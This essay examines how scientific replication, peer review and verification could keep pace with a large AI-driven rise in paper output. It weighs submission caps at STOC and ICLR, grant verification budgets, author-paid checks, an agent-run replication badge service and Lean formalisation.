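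SCORE drew its papers from roughly 30,000 articles, and its replications covered about 0.5% of them. With ten times as many articles, the same effort would have covered 0.05%, and keeping coverage at 0.5% would have taken ten times as many replications, or 1,640. AI can help plan replications and analyse the data, but it can't shorten the time it takes for patients to recover or children to grow up. Fields that depend on such studies can't maintain their coverage at ten times the output with the current number of replicators.

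Output in these fields may not grow tenfold, though, because the original studies also need patients, laboratories and time. There is some evidence of this on arXiv, where listings in experimental nuclear physics grew by only 2.6% in 2026, compared with 20% in theoretical high-energy physics and 34% in mathematics. If every new paper required a new experiment, a field that spent a fixed share of its money on replication could keep replicating the same fraction of its papers however large it grew.

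The number of papers can still grow faster than the number of experiments if researchers write more papers about each experiment. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers that make small variations on one theme. If ten such papers report the same experiment, one good replication can test most of their claims. Replicators could then measure coverage by the share of experiments they repeat, which would fall more slowly than the share of papers they replicate.

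### Who would do the work

Kubota and colleagues attribute the shortage of replications partly to incentives. A researcher who spends weeks repeating someone else's study helps everyone who might have relied on it, but bears the burden personally. Replications are hard to publish, count for less than original work and can damage careers.

AI can make each replication take less time, but researchers can earn greater rewards by spending the time they save on new papers. One study found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their own research groups 1.4 years earlier. Someone who uses the same tools to check other people's papers has little prospect of similar rewards.

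Peer reviewers are unlikely to take on the work either. ICML 2026 involved more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026). More than a fifth of surveyed reviewers whom the conference had forbidden to use language models admitted using one. Nee and colleagues point out that if output grows by some factor and reviewing capacity doesn't, the time available per paper shrinks by the same factor. A reviewer who now spends six hours on a paper would have 36 minutes if output grew tenfold.

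Large-scale replication would therefore need people whose job is to do it, such as staff at replication institutes, or students who do it as part of their training. Even the automated service that Brodeur and Barbarioli propose would use volunteer graduate students for quality control, and these volunteers would have the same weak incentives as other replicators.

### A verification budget in every grant

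Nee and colleagues want funders to set aside money for checking, alongside the money for staff and computing. The checking money could pay for replication, formalisation or an independent review of the code. Its main advantage is that it would grow automatically with funded research. If a replication costs two and a half times as much as the original study, a field could replicate 1% of its studies for about 2.5% of the total cost of the original studies.

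Providing that money would probably mean funding fewer original studies. Grant holders who chose their own checkers might also choose friendly ones, so it would be safer for the funder to pool the money and pick both the papers and the checkers.

The budget would also miss many of the cheapest papers, since a paper that costs $15 to write doesn't need a grant. Checking even 1% of such papers, at $670 per check, would add $6.70 to the average cost of a paper, almost half of what it cost to write.

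### Limits on submissions

STOC 2027 allows each author at most five submissions. Its organisers say AI has made it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. They worry that the 99-member programme committee could not properly discuss a very large number of papers, that authors unfamiliar with the field's standards would submit mediocre work, and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results.

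The cap deals with the first of these worries. To address the others, STOC also made submissions public, put the authors' names on them and required a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Watching all 1,665 videos would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each committee member, so reviewers can check whether an author understands the work in fairly little time, though the videos don't test whether the proof is right.

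Submissions doubled anyway, to slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 that the organisers had thought reasonable to expect. The number might have risen more without the new rules, but there is no way to tell. A cap per author limits how many papers one person with an automated system can submit, but not the total if more people start submitting.

ICLR set a looser limit of 20 papers per author, which fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded the year before. It also allows each author only one submission with no author qualified to review for the conference. About a fifth of submissions in 2026 had no qualified author, and those that reached full review were accepted about half as often as papers by committee members. ICLR's organisers admit that this second rule will hurt some good researchers, such as those who normally publish in another field. The rule also gives qualified reviewers a reason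 to lend their names to papers they did not work on.

Caps protect reviewers' time, which is reason enough to have them. They do much less to protect the literature, because a rejected or surplus paper can still appear on a preprint server or at another conference, where AI systems and people can find it.

### A shared replication service

Brodeur and Barbarioli propose that a journal run every computational paper through a set of AI agents as soon as the author uploads it. The agents would extract the results, run the code, look for errors in the code and data, and try reasonable alternative analyses. Each part of the analysis would get a green, amber or red badge. Editors and authors would see the results before publication, and readers would see them afterwards.

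Brodeur and Barbarioli argue that publishers won't build such a service on their own because most of the benefit would go to others. They want the US National Science Foundation to pay for a three-year pilot, starting with 50 journals. From the third year, federal agencies would require badges from researchers seeking to extend a grant or get a new one.

The strongest argument for the service is that it would find a coding error before anyone had built on the result, while the author still had a reason to fix it. It would also remove the problem of selection within participating journals, because every eligible paper would go through the same check.

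A green badge would mean only that the output matched the paper, which is not replication in the sense used here, despite the service's name. Readers could easily mistake the badge for a sign that the finding was true. If every journal used the same agents, every journal would miss the same errors, and authors would have good reason to learn what those agents overlook. Making grants depend on the badges as early as the third year seems premature, since a researcher could then lose funding over a false alarm. Even if the pilot succeeded, its 15,000 papers would be only about one in 600 of those published in the three years, at the current rate of three million a year.

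### Making authors pay for the check or supply it

Another option is to charge authors for checking. A fee of $670 would hardly matter to a well-funded laboratory, but it would multiply the cost of a $15 paper by about 45 and make mass production much less attractive. It would also exclude researchers without funding, unless journals waived the fee for them. If authors paid checkers directly, the checkers may want to keep them as customers, so journals would have to collect the fees and assign the checkers.

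Authors could instead do the checking themselves, since they already have the files and know what they meant. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes software that translates an author's paper into Lean and prompts the author to clarify any statement that could mean more than one thing. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. None of STOC's five new rules requires a formal proof, but a theory conference could soon reasonably ask for one.

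Less demanding checks also seem to help. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that comments on papers privately before submission. In a survey of authors who used it at ICML, 35% of respondents with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer, but even a much lower percentage would mean that it prevented many errors with little work for reviewers.

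The more easily readers can repeat an author's check, the more they can trust it. Anyone can run Lean on a formal proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Anyone with the data and enough computing power can re-run an analysis. But readers can't confirm that an experiment took place from the author's own report of repeating it successfully. For papers with significant AI involvement, NeurIPS asks authors for an audit trail showing that they followed its rules. The trail can help an outsider check how a paper was written, but only if someone takes the time to read it.

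### Papers that nobody uses

One reply is that most papers need no check because nobody relies on them. If 90,000 of the 100,000 papers have no influence, replicators can concentrate on the other 10,000, and the growth in output might hardly matter. Nee and colleagues cite evidence that AI-assisted research attracts 22% less follow-up work, which suggests that many of the additional papers may have little influence.

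This reply assumes that readers are scarce, but AI systems can read papers that no person would bother with. Trehan and Chopra's system, for instance, generated ideas by combining pairs of published papers. Small error rates can compound when a system builds on many findings. If each finding has an independent 90% chance of being right, a conclusion that depends on three findings has a 73% chance that all of them are right. If it depends on ten, the chance is 35%.

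The same systems could also check a result before using it. An AI system building on a theorem could formalise the proof, and one using a computational result could re-run the code. The number of checks would then grow with how often papers are used rather than how many there are, and whoever benefited from a check would pay for it. If the systems published the outcomes of their checks, others would not have to repeat them. But a system can't repeat a drug trial before building on it, so people still have to decide in advance which trials to replicate and who will pay.
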